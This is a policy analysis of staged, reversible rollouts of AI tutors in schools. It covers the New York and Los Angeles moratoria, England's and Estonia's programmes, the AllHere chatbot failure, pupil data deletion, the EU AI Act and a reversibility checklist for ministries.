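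Halving the size of the harm has the same effect as halving its probability. So someone who thinks harm is unlikely or slight should launch quickly unless the contract is very hard to leave, and someone who thinks it is fairly likely should almost always run a pilot. The Turkish trial suggests that a tutor that refuses to give answers belongs nearer the top of the table than an ordinary chatbot. Nobody has good estimates for either kind of tool over several years.

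Perfect measurement is the least realistic assumption, but dropping it lowers the total only a little if the ministry uses a sensible rule. With 100 pilot schools, 100 comparison schools and a standard error of 0.033 SD, a ministry that expands whenever the estimate is above zero still gets about 9,640, though it also buys half of all useless tutors. If it requires a discounted gain of 0.04 SD, as in the table of gates, the total is about 8,760 and only one useless tutor in eight gets through. If it requires statistical significance at the 5% level, the total falls to about 6,670, because it rejects nearly one in three tutors that work. Applying a scientific journal's standard can therefore deprive pupils of more learning than the pilot year does.

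### What a year of delay costs

If the tutor works, a pilot with 10% of pupils leaves the other 90,000 without it for a year. Each misses a gain of 0.08 standard deviations, for a total of 7,200. At the pace of US fifth-graders, that is as much as 18,000 pupils would miss by losing a full year's progress in the subject. If the tutor does harm, the pilot spares the same 90,000 pupils a total loss of 9,000. With a 40% chance that the tutor works and a 20% chance that it does harm, the expected loss from waiting is 2,880 and the expected harm avoided is 1,800, so doing the pilot first has an expected net loss of 1,080 standard deviations.

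Each further stage also delays any benefit. The schedule above offers the tutor to 500 schools in the second year instead of all 1,000. If the tutor works, this forgoes a further gain of 50,000 × 0.08 = 4,000, or 1,600 after allowing for the chance that it doesn't. In the example, the extra stage adds no information because the pilot has already revealed the true effect. In a real school system, it shows whether the gain survives in ordinary schools, where human tutoring programmes usually lose much of their effect. A school system could reasonably skip stage 3 if its pilot was precise and ran in typical schools, but not if it ran in 20 hand-picked schools.

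A shorter pilot would reduce the delay, but it would need far more schools to detect the smaller gain.

### Go slow, move now, or pause

In *3 reasons why 'going slow to go fast' is the right approach*, Winthrop of the Brookings Institution argues that schools should build their use of AI on evidence from the field. The title implies that starting cautiously can save time overall, and South Korea's experience supports this. A one-semester trial in a few hundred schools would have delayed the country's AI textbooks by less than their failure has delayed a second attempt.

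Supporters of going slow also doubt the evidence that companies offer. Nicole Barnes of the American Psychological Association, who led its September 2026 report on educational technology, told Oliveira in *New York and Los Angeles Ban Student-Facing AI (For Now)* that many apps mislead the public by presenting figures on engagement and use as if they showed learning. According to the Los Angeles public radio newsroom LAist, a January 2026 Brookings study concluded that the risks of AI in classrooms currently outweigh the benefits. The study drew on interviews in 50 countries, which can show what worries people but can't measure effects on learning.

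If every school system waits for evidence from schools already using AI tutors, that evidence will never exist. Expanding slowly is useful only if a trial is running during the wait.

People who want to move now argue that pupils are already using AI. In Estonia, between 64% and 90% of students were using commercial tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork before the government acted, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study from a network for public servants. The survey *Student engagement with AI tools in learning* (2025), which covered 15,631 Estonian pupils in grades 6 to 12, found that they were taking up AI faster than schools could adapt. So pupils at a school that waits still use AI, but through products that companies designed to produce finished answers quickly, and the Turkish trial found that this kind of access lowered exam scores. On this view, waiting also carries a risk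 of harm.

The other half of the case is about fairness. In England, one in four disadvantaged pupils gets at least a grade 5 in English and maths at GCSE, the exams taken at age 16, compared with over half of other pupils. The UK government's January 2026 announcement, *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, points out that children from wealthier families are far more likely to have a tutor. A delay does those families little harm, because their children have human help anyway. If a tutor adds 0.08 SD, delaying it by a year for 450,000 pupils would forgo a gain of 36,000 in the units used above.

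Neither argument has enough evidence. Ministers support theirs with the finding that one-to-one tutoring speeds up learning by about five months, but that figure is for tutoring in general, and no trial has shown that an AI tutor working alone matches it. An AI tutor could also widen the gap, since the strongest pupils gained most in Sierra Leone. The argument from existing chatbots works only if pupils switch to the school's version. ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* reported before Estonia's launch that reluctant students were one of the developers' two main problems.

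Those who want a pause think that schools shouldn't experiment on children at all until companies have shown that their products are safe. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reported that one parent spoke of "the guinea pig generation" and that candidates for Chicago's school board were signing a pledge for a three-year moratorium. The strongest argument for a pause is that pupils who go without chatbots at 12 or 13 will have plenty of later opportunities to use them, whereas learning to work through confusion shouldn't wait. Nathan Kraai, director of innovation at a Massachusetts school for boys in grades 4 to 9, makes this point in *What Playgrounds Can Teach Us About AI in Schools*, though he sees both sides.

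A pause can also change what companies sell. Education Week (2026) quoted experts who think restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features from their products. One of them, Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University, supports turning off the most problematic features but would rather have schools or communities decide than set one rule for a huge district.

Kraai makes the main argument against waiting, that pupils may leave school without having learned to judge AI while adults were around to help. A pause on school devices also does not cover pupils' phones.

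In the worked example, if the ministry pauses for a year while another school system runs a trial, and the results carry over, it gets 9,600, only 120 less than with its own pilot. If nobody learns anything during that year and the ministry then starts its own pilot, the total falls to 6,520. A ministry that pauses should therefore run a trial, or at least name a trial elsewhere whose results will end the pause. The case for a pause is strongest for young children, because nearly all the trials of AI tutors were with pupils aged 11 or older.

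### The moratoria in New York and Los Angeles

The two largest school districts in the United States announced AI moratoria on 2 September 2026. Both had banned ChatGPT in 2022–23 and later reversed the bans, according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. In March 2026 New York had proposed leaving most decisions to individual teachers. It withdrew the draft after a backlash, and schools chancellor Kamar Samuels admitted that it had "missed the mark".

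Under New York City's new policy, which lasts for the 2026–27 school year, schools may not use any software that lets pupils in eighth grade or below interact with generative AI. This restriction covers nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the system's pupils, from two-year-olds to eighth graders, who are about 13 (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). The policy also bans companion chatbots in every grade.

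There are exceptions for assistive technology for pupils with disabilities, for multilingual learners, and for career programmes such as computer science. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade, monitor behaviour or make decisions about pupils, according to *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, the school system's policy page.

High schools can apply to join one of five pilots, with a limit of 50,000 pupils in total and five classes per school. The maths tool, Edia, coaches pupils step by step for at most 20 minutes a week in class and never for homework. The limit for Quill, the writing tool, is 15 minutes. No pupil may be in more than one pilot.

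These limits protect pupils but make effects hard to measure. Twenty minutes a week over a 36-week year is 12 hours. At Tennessee's rate of gain, that would produce about 0.09 SD if every pupil used the full 12 hours.

The moratorium is due to end after a year, and the city has not tied its end to any result. A Technology in Schools Coalition of students, parents, teachers, unions, officials and experts will deliver recommendations in April 2027, before an end-of-year test could show what pupils in the pilots learned. Samuels wrote that the system was still developing "a limited evaluation plan". Schools apply to take part and officials review each application, so participating schools will be keener than average unless officials choose among them by lot. The coalition would learn little about the younger grades even from a good evaluation, because all five pilots are in high schools. The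 moratorium also covers grades 6 to 8, where Tennessee's pupils probably gained a little. A few pilots in those grades would have been more useful for the decision the city faces next year.

A Los Angeles school district spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restriction on AI use covers all students for the 2026–27 school year while the district reviews instructional use and safeguards. Before the restriction, students aged 13 or over could use approved AI tools after taking a course in digital citizenship. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the change affects about 378,000 students.

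The Los Angeles rule applies to the district's laptops and tablets, where filtering software blocks any site or app it classes as AI. Pupils can use AI on their own devices unless they are signed in to their school account. Teachers are exempt. As in New York, the end of the pause depends on a process rather than a result. A board committee will recommend a policy by the end of the school year, and its last scheduled meeting is on 7 April 2027. The committee's chair, Kelly Gonez, told Dale that she wouldn't expect "a pause for forever".

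The move followed a June resolution that limited screen time. According to L.A. Unified, the resolution also calls for a public report on all existing classroom technology contracts. Such a report would have been useful when the district bought 120,000 iPads.

Los Angeles has no pilot, so it will depend on evidence from elsewhere, including Chicago, Clark County in Nevada and Miami-Dade, the other three of the five largest districts. Chicago and Clark County allow approved tools, and Miami-Dade has carried out one of the country's largest rollouts of AI for pupils. If these districts don't measure learning, Los Angeles will choose next summer with little more information than it had in September.

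Neither district fully controls the software covered by its moratorium. Google announced in the autumn that schools could use its search engine only if they opted in to AI, and Los Angeles was reviewing the announcement in November (Yu, 2026, *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*).

### England's AI tutors

England plans to move from a few dozen schools to the whole country in about a year. In June 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) awarded eight research contracts, each worth £300,000 before tax, under its Pioneer programme. Ministers publicised the six British winners, and the other two were Google and Flint. A few weeks later, Google had dropped out and PA Consulting had replaced it (Kenney, 2026, *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools*). The government said it does not offer one supplier better terms than the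 others.

Each company works with three or four partner schools that have at least 500 pupils in Years 9 and 10 between them. That makes 24 to 32 schools and at least 4,000 pupils, while the planned national programme is more than 100 times as large. DSIT's April tender notice, *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, also requires partner schools to have good inspection ratings, and at least three of the partner schools must have an above-average share of pupils on free school meals. The tutors will therefore start in well-run schools with many poor pupils, and the results may overstate how well they would work in struggling schools. DSIT said that from September 2026 it might add schools in poorer areas or with weaker technology.

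The plan does have several points where the government could stop, and it comes closer to a system of gates than any other current national plan. The Pioneer contracts cover only research, and DSIT's July award notice states that the government would have to buy the tutors through a separate process. National benchmarks will check that AI models meet minimum standards before trials in schools. A separate testbed programme is meant to identify promising products. The Education Endowment Foundation's *New partnership with the Department for Education* describes up to 100 rapid evaluations, followed by up to 15 randomised trials or similarly robust studies of the most promising tools, for which the foundation will pay £7 million.

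The tender notices and press releases set no minimum learning gain that a tutor must reach before launch. The UK government expects suppliers to report on their own impact at the end of the pilot phase, which leaves the judgement to the companies that would benefit most from a good result. The schedule also leaves very little time for a trial. The government wants tutors in schools by the end of 2027, so a trial lasting a full school year would have had to start by autumn 2026. In July 2026, the government's page on the programme, *AI Classroom Tutors*, still listed it in the "Discovery" phase.

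It is also unclear who would take the decision. After DSIT awarded the contracts, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the department. DSIT had run the programme with the Department for Education, and Kenney could not establish which department would take over. A gate needs a named owner whose duty passes to a successor when governments reorganise. England could still fix most of this by treating 2027 as the start of a phase-in. Demand will probably exceed the support companies can give in the first year, so a lottery among the schools that want a tutor would cost little and would not delay any school that could have started earlier.

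### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia's AI Leap, launched in 2025, included all 154 upper secondary schools from the start so that access would not depend on which school a pupil attended. It covered about 4,900 teachers and 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11. Participation is voluntary. The pupils' app, built with OpenAI and the University of Tartu, is based on ChatGPT but asks questions before it helps. Developers test it against 19 criteria from educational psychologists.

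Estonia didn't stage its rollout by school, but it gave teachers access before pupils. Teachers received premium accounts for ChatGPT and Gemini in August 2025 and worked in groups to decide how to use them. The developers tested the pupils' app with about 900 pupils between October and December. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* had given 1 September 2025 as the start date for pupils' access, but schools had no legal basis for using AI in lessons until parliament changed the law in December. Pupils got the app in late January. The delay of almost five months gave teachers time to prepare, whereas South Korea kept to its launch date and cut the preparation.

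By March 2026, 71% of teachers and 7,700 pupils had activated their accounts. Just under half of those pupils used the app each week, which is fewer than one in five of the pupils eligible. Apolitical notes that the programme isn't trying to raise use for its own sake. But if most pupils stay with ordinary ChatGPT, the programme can't do much about the problem that justified it. The pilot year's budget was €4 million, half of it from private partners, or about €200 per pupil. That includes the work with teachers, but is still far more than the $15 licence Tennessee paid for.

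The University of Tartu is running a large randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, using chat logs, standardised tests and measures of motivation and persistence. Giving every school access at once makes it hard to find similar pupils without the app to compare with, so the trial may show more about how to use the app than about whether pupils needed it. The results were due in late 2026 and do not appear to be out yet.

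The timetable for expansion did not depend on them. AI Leap scheduled 10,000 new tenth-graders and 28,000 vocational students for autumn 2026, nearly double the number in the first year, according to its *For whom and when*. However, Laura Kalda, the programme's chief operations officer, told Irish parliamentarians that it was not approaching primary pupils yet and was "waiting for an impact study there", according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*.

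## Making a rollout reversible

Reversibility is how fully, how fast and at what cost a school system can undo a programme. In the worked example for 100,000 pupils, giving everyone an AI tutor at once was better than running a pilot only if the chance of being unable to stop was below about 18%. A ministry can lower that chance, but it must do most of this before it signs a contract, while companies still want its business and schools still have their books.

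Some effects of a rollout can't be reversed. Pupils can't get back the lessons that a useless tutor displaced, and some losses in earlier programmes appeared only years later. A ministry can hope to keep or recover the money it hasn't yet spent, its printed materials, pupils' data, teachers' ability to work without the tutor, its freedom to change the rules, and some public trust.

### When the supplier fails

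On 20 March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot meant to answer questions from pupils and parents and point each pupil to suitable work. AllHere, a Boston start-up, had a five-year contract to build it for up to $6 million. On 14 June, AllHere put most of its staff on unpaid leave and the district switched the chatbot off. *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that officials said they had no hint of trouble until that day.

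The district couldn't simply keep Ed running, because AllHere employed the people who monitored its replies. Pupils could still find their grades and assignments through ordinary menus, and few missed the chatbot. A month later, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that most schools didn't have the system and that it was hard to find anyone who had used it. Losing an AI tutor that whole classes used every week would have been much more disruptive.

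A careful buyer could have seen that AllHere was a risky choice. The contract averaged $1.2 million a year, half the company's 2023 revenue. *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (Young, 2024) quotes the consultant Michael Feldstein, who guessed that connecting the district's many data systems could cost ten times what AllHere was getting. Publicity was not a reliable guide, since Time magazine had just listed AllHere among the world's top education technology companies. Prosecutors charged its founder with fraud in November 2024, so a buyer should ask for audited accounts rather than rely on a company's own claims.

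The Los Angeles school district lost about $3 million on AllHere's chatbot, and would have lost more if it had paid everything in advance. Keierleber (2024) reports in *Ed tech startup behind L.A. schools' failed $6M AI chatbot* that AllHere had $18,000 in savings when it went through bankruptcy, and that it couldn't collect the remaining $2.88 million because it hadn't delivered what it promised. Districts would limit their losses further by paying after each term for service already received.

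Devices are easier to reuse than licences if the buyer purchases them separately. Los Angeles paid a single price for each iPad and its Pearson curriculum, and got little of the money back. A ministry should buy tablets that work with any software and get a separate price for the tutor.

### Buying textbooks back in Sweden

Swedish schools rapidly expanded their use of laptops and tablets from around 2010. In 2023 the national government began paying schools to buy printed books again. According to the Swedish Government's *Government investing in more reading time and less screen time*, the government set aside SEK 685 million that year and SEK 658 million in 2024, then proposed SEK 755 million for 2025 and SEK 555 million a year after that. The grant covers about 1.2 million pupils, so SEK 555 million comes to roughly SEK 460, or $50, per pupil each year, more than three times the price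 of a Khanmigo licence.

Funding alone did not achieve the aim of one textbook per pupil per subject. From July 2024 the law also required schools to give pupils access to textbooks, but in September 2026 the education minister was still proposing a rule that every subject must use one. A ministry that adopts an AI tutor for maths faces a smaller version of this problem, and can avoid it at almost no extra cost by keeping the books it already has and replacing them on the usual schedule.

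Sweden's experience is weaker evidence that screens damage reading than is often claimed. *Szwecja* (2026), a report in the Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik, gives the latest figures from PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds. In 2025 one in three Swedish pupils fell below the basic level in reading, up from 18% in 2018. Four days before a general election, the education minister, Simona Mohamsson, blamed screens and announced that schools would withdraw pupils' laptops and tablets.

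Devices alone don't easily explain the timing of Sweden's reading decline. The country's average PISA reading score rose from 483 in 2012 to 506 in 2018, while schools were handing out laptops, and then fell to 487 in 2022. The National Agency for Education found that pupils read much less in school in 2021 than in 2011, according to Regeringskansliet's *Regeringen genomför reformer för att förbättra elevers läsförmåga och läsning i skolan* (2026), a Swedish government press release. Screens may have replaced some of that reading, but schools could also have cut it for other reasons. Kyodo News' *Swedish schools turn back to paper amid worries over digital impact* reports that some researchers point instead to demographic change and the difficulties of pupils from immigrant families.

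There is better evidence for two narrower claims. People understand a text somewhat better on paper than on a screen, especially if it is factual. *Sweden Hit the Brakes on the Digital Classroom* (Steele, 2026), an opinion article, cites a 2019 review of 33 experiments with 2,799 participants that found this. But the experiments compare ways of reading a text, so they can't measure how years of lessons with laptops affect a child's reading.

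The other claim is that devices distract pupils. In the 2022 PISA tests, nearly 30% of Swedish pupils said classmates' devices often distracted them in maths lessons, and these pupils scored 15 points lower than others from similar backgrounds. The OECD, which runs the tests, warns that this is only an association. Even if distraction caused the whole gap, ending it would raise the national average by about 4.5 points, less than a quarter of the fall in maths between 2018 and 2022.

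The evidence for returning to books is no better. In Regeringskansliet's *Försämrade Pisa-resultat visar att regeringens skolsatsningar är nödvändiga* (2026), the government argued that the 2025 decline showed how important its school reforms were. A sceptic could equally argue that two years of new textbooks hadn't helped. Sweden could have tested whether the textbooks helped by drawing lots for which municipalities got the grant first, since a reversal can be tested in the same way as a rollout.

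The reversal is also partial. In January 2024 the government dropped a plan to make national tests for nine-year-olds digital, but in July 2026 it ordered digital final tests for older pupils, according to Regeringskansliet's *Regeringen ger Skolverket i uppdrag att utveckla och tillhandahålla digitala nationella slutprov* (2026). So schools that withdraw laptops will still have to prepare pupils to take exams on them.

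### Getting pupils' data back

inBloom was an American non-profit that planned to store pupil records from many states in one place, so that different companies' learning software could use them. The Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation gave it $100 million. By January 2013 nine states with more than 11 million pupils had joined. Parents feared that companies would exploit their children's records, and six states had pulled out by November. In March 2014 New York's legislature banned the state from sharing identifiable pupil data with services of this kind, and inBloom announced its closure a month later (Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan (2017), in *The Legacy of inBloom*, give the full history).

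Removing the data seems to have been fairly easy. Louisiana had withdrawn its records in 2013, as Education Week (2014) reported, and New York ordered inBloom to delete what it held. inBloom was still operating and could carry out the order, and many of the states had never uploaded records. New York had a harder problem because it had hired other companies to build dashboards and a data portal on inBloom's database, and had promised the federal government such tools in return for a grant. *In New York, Another Setback for inBloom* (Herold, 2014) quotes a state spokesman who said only that the department would "explore and pursue alternate paths". A ministry should therefore make sure that no other system, such as school reports or timetables, needs the tutor's data to work.

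Deletion is much harder when the company has collapsed. ConnectEDU, which ran a college and career planning service, filed for bankruptcy in April 2014 with 20 million student records. Seattle's school district demanded deletion that spring, as its contract allowed, but ConnectEDU had no employees left to do it, and the records went to a buyer. *Millions of Student Records Sold in Bankruptcy Case* (Molnar, 2014) reports that the buyer confirmed the deletion on 28 October, six months after the bankruptcy filing. The buyer also wrote to nearly 500,000 users to offer deletion, and fewer than 1% accepted. A contract should make deletion automatic, because nearly all the data will survive if families have to ask.

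The AllHere contract made all data the district's exclusive property and required AllHere to delete a pupil's information on request. But a former AllHere engineer alleged that the company had unnecessarily shared pupils' personal details with other firms and had sent seven of every eight chatbot requests through servers abroad. Officials said this would have breached the contract. A district can't demand the deletion of copies it doesn't know about, so it needs a list of every company that handles pupils' messages, including the one that supplies the language model.

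AI tutors also make a rollout harder to reverse because a company can't easily remove what a model has learned from a pupil's conversations, even if it deletes them from its records. Parental permission, which the UK government has promised to require, doesn't solve this, because a parent who later withdraws it can't fully undo the training. A ministry that wants a reversible programme should ban training on pupils' messages, at least in the early stages, though this would make it harder for companies to improve their tutors.

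### Teachers, mandates and public trust

Teachers who rely on a tutor to choose exercises and spot mistakes may get out of practice at both, and new teachers may never learn these skills. Repairing that loss can require changes to teacher training. Sweden's government has set new training targets so that new teachers know how to choose and use textbooks, and it wants them trained in handwriting exercises too. Such training takes years to affect classrooms. Keeping one lesson plan without AI for every unit the tutor covers, and having each teacher use some of them every term, costs much less. The ministry should also own the instructions and materials that teachers write for the tutor, and be able to export them.

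Legal mandates are slow to undo because repealing them takes a separate procedure. Sweden's preschool curriculum required teachers to give every child access to digital tools. When the government changed its mind, it had to commission a review and amend the curriculum before preschools could stop. In South Korea, publishers are suing over a compulsory market that the state promised and then withdrew. A ministry can avoid both problems by permitting an AI tutor instead of requiring one, and by setting an end date for the permission. Officials who want to continue then have to justify renewal with results.

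Public trust is the hardest thing to recover, and a programme can lose it without doing any proven harm. Bulger and colleagues found no misuse of data by inBloom, and several people they interviewed thought its security was better than most school districts'. But parents and activists couldn't get clear answers about what inBloom was for or how long it would keep records. Between 2013 and early 2017, state legislatures introduced more than 400 bills on pupil data.

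Good communication isn't always enough to keep a rollout going. Jefferson County in Colorado trained its teachers and made videos about inBloom that other districts admired, but it still left the project after opponents won a majority on its school board. Its former superintendent, Cynthia Stevenson, thought the district should have spent about a year on public meetings before starting. That might have helped, but it might also have given opponents an extra year to organise.

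In Los Angeles, the chatbot Ed did damage that continued after it was gone. In February 2026 the FBI searched the home and office of the superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, and sources linked the search to the AllHere contract. Carvalho denied wrongdoing and had not been charged when he resigned in June (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure*, 2026). The district's moratorium on generative AI followed in September. LA Local's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) ties the moratorium to a new policy on screen time, so Ed was at most one cause. Still, a company that offers Los Angeles a better tutor next year will have to win over parents who remember both Ed and the iPads.

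### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, counts software that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk, including when the results steer a pupil's learning. An AI tutor that judges what a pupil knows and picks the next exercise is probably high-risk, though one that only answers questions may not be. Companies that sell high-risk systems must build in human oversight, including a way to halt the system safely. Schools that use them must assign trained staff to oversee them, keep their logs for at least six months, and suspend any system they have reason to think presents a risk.

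None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin (2026)). It postponed the start for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in education, to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Garrigues. Systems already on the market also have a grace period, whose scope the new law clarifies (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Under the 2024 text, that period ends when the company significantly changes the system's design. A ministry that buys a tutor in early 2027 could therefore use it for some time before the duties apply, so it should write them into its contract.

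Two other duties under the Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer pupils' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban matters for tutors that talk. Companies and schools must also take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use these systems, as the law blog Data Protection Report (2026) explains. Data protection law in both the EU and the UK also requires a company that processes data for a school to delete or return that data when the service ends.

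England relies on guidance, not law, for the safety of AI products in schools. The Department for Education first published its expectations for generative AI in January 2025 and expanded them a year later. They include filtering harmful content, security, data protection and testing, and the newer version adds pupils' mental health and the risk that a tool does their thinking for them. Companies are bound by these standards only if a contract requires it. Like most of the EU's AI Act, the standards deal with how a product behaves while pupils use it, so the ministry has to secure the right to leave, the printed books and the spare lesson plans itself.

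### A checklist and a rehearsal

A promise that a programme is reversible means little until someone has tried to reverse it. The ministry can do this during the pilot by switching the tutor off in every pilot school for a week, on a date that only a few officials know. Officials time how long it takes to block every account, teachers use their backup lesson plans, and the company has to deliver a full copy of the data by a deadline.

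Rehearsing a week without the tutor should have little effect on learning. If the tutor raises scores by 0.08 SD over a 36-week year, students would lose about 0.002 SD. The ministry should also run one rehearsal without the supplier's help, using only its own controls and its latest copy of the data, in case the supplier goes bankrupt.

The thresholds below are examples, and a ministry should set its own before it sees any bids.

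| What to check | The programme passes if |
|---|---|
| Ending the contract | The ministry can leave at the end of any term with 60 days' notice, without giving a reason or paying a penalty |
| Payment | Schools pay after each term, and pay nothing for weeks when the tutor was unavailable |
| Supplier's finances | Audited accounts show a year's running costs in reserve, and this contract would be under a quarter of the company's revenue |
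| Export | Staff can open a complete copy of one school's records without the company's software, within ten working days of asking |
| Deletion | Thirty days after the ministry asks for the deletion of an invented pupil, an outside auditor finds no trace at the company or its subcontractors |
| Training | The contract bans training models on pupils' messages, and the auditor confirms it |
| Printed materials | Inspectors visit 20 schools chosen by lot and find printed books for every topic the tutor covers |
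| Lessons without AI | In the same schools, every teacher can produce a usable plan for next week's lesson without the tutor |
| End date | Permission to use the tutor lapses on a published date unless the minister or board votes to renew it |
| Switch-off | The ministry blocks every account within one school day, and at least 95% of that week's lessons go ahead |
| Other systems | Reports, timetables and grades keep working during the switch-off |
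| Public answers | A public page lists the data collected and every company that receives it, and parents get answers within ten school days |

The AllHere project would have failed the finance check before anyone signed. The deletion test needs one exception because schools in the EU will have to keep logs for six months. The company should hand those logs to the ministry before it deletes its own copy.

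A failed check doesn't have to end the programme. If the export arrives in a format nobody can read, the ministry can hold the programme at its current size until the company fixes the export. A programme that fails the switch-off test shouldn't expand, because every extra school would make it harder to stop.

### What easy exit costs

Companies will reasonably object that easy exit raises prices, because a company that may lose its customer after a year has to recover its costs sooner. It may also invest less in adapting the product, and small firms may not bid at all.

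The earlier example shows how much extra a ministry could afford to pay for the right to leave a contract early. A licence for 100,000 pupils costs $1.5 million a year, so a four-year contract with no early exit costs $6 million. Suppose the tutor has a 40% chance of working, and the ministry finds out after a year and leaves if it doesn't. The ministry then expects to pay for 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2 years, or $3.3 million, so the right to leave would be worth buying even if it raised the price by 80%. If earlier trials had already made the ministry 90% sure that the tutor works, it would expect to pay for 3.7 years, and the right would be worth only about 8% extra on licence fees alone. Easy exit is therefore worth most when the evidence is weak, and a ministry can reasonably sign a longer contract once its own trials have shown a gain.

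A government can also reduce the premium by paying separately for work that is useful only to it, such as matching the tutor to the national curriculum. The company then doesn't need years of guaranteed subscriptions to recover that cost. South Korea's publishers received no such payment, which left them exposed to losses when the policy changed.

The other objection is that teachers won't learn to use a tutor that might disappear. This may explain some of the low use in South Korea. Keeping spare lesson plans up to date also takes time that teachers could spend learning to use the tutor well, and some teachers may treat the spare plans as permission to ignore it.

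A ministry can deal with part of this by promising to keep the tutor until the end of the school year, except in an emergency, so that teachers can plan a full year around it. Training should focus on skills that are useful with any product, such as reading a pupil's conversation to find where the reasoning went wrong. The ministry should also tell teachers exactly which results would end the programme, so they can judge how likely that is.
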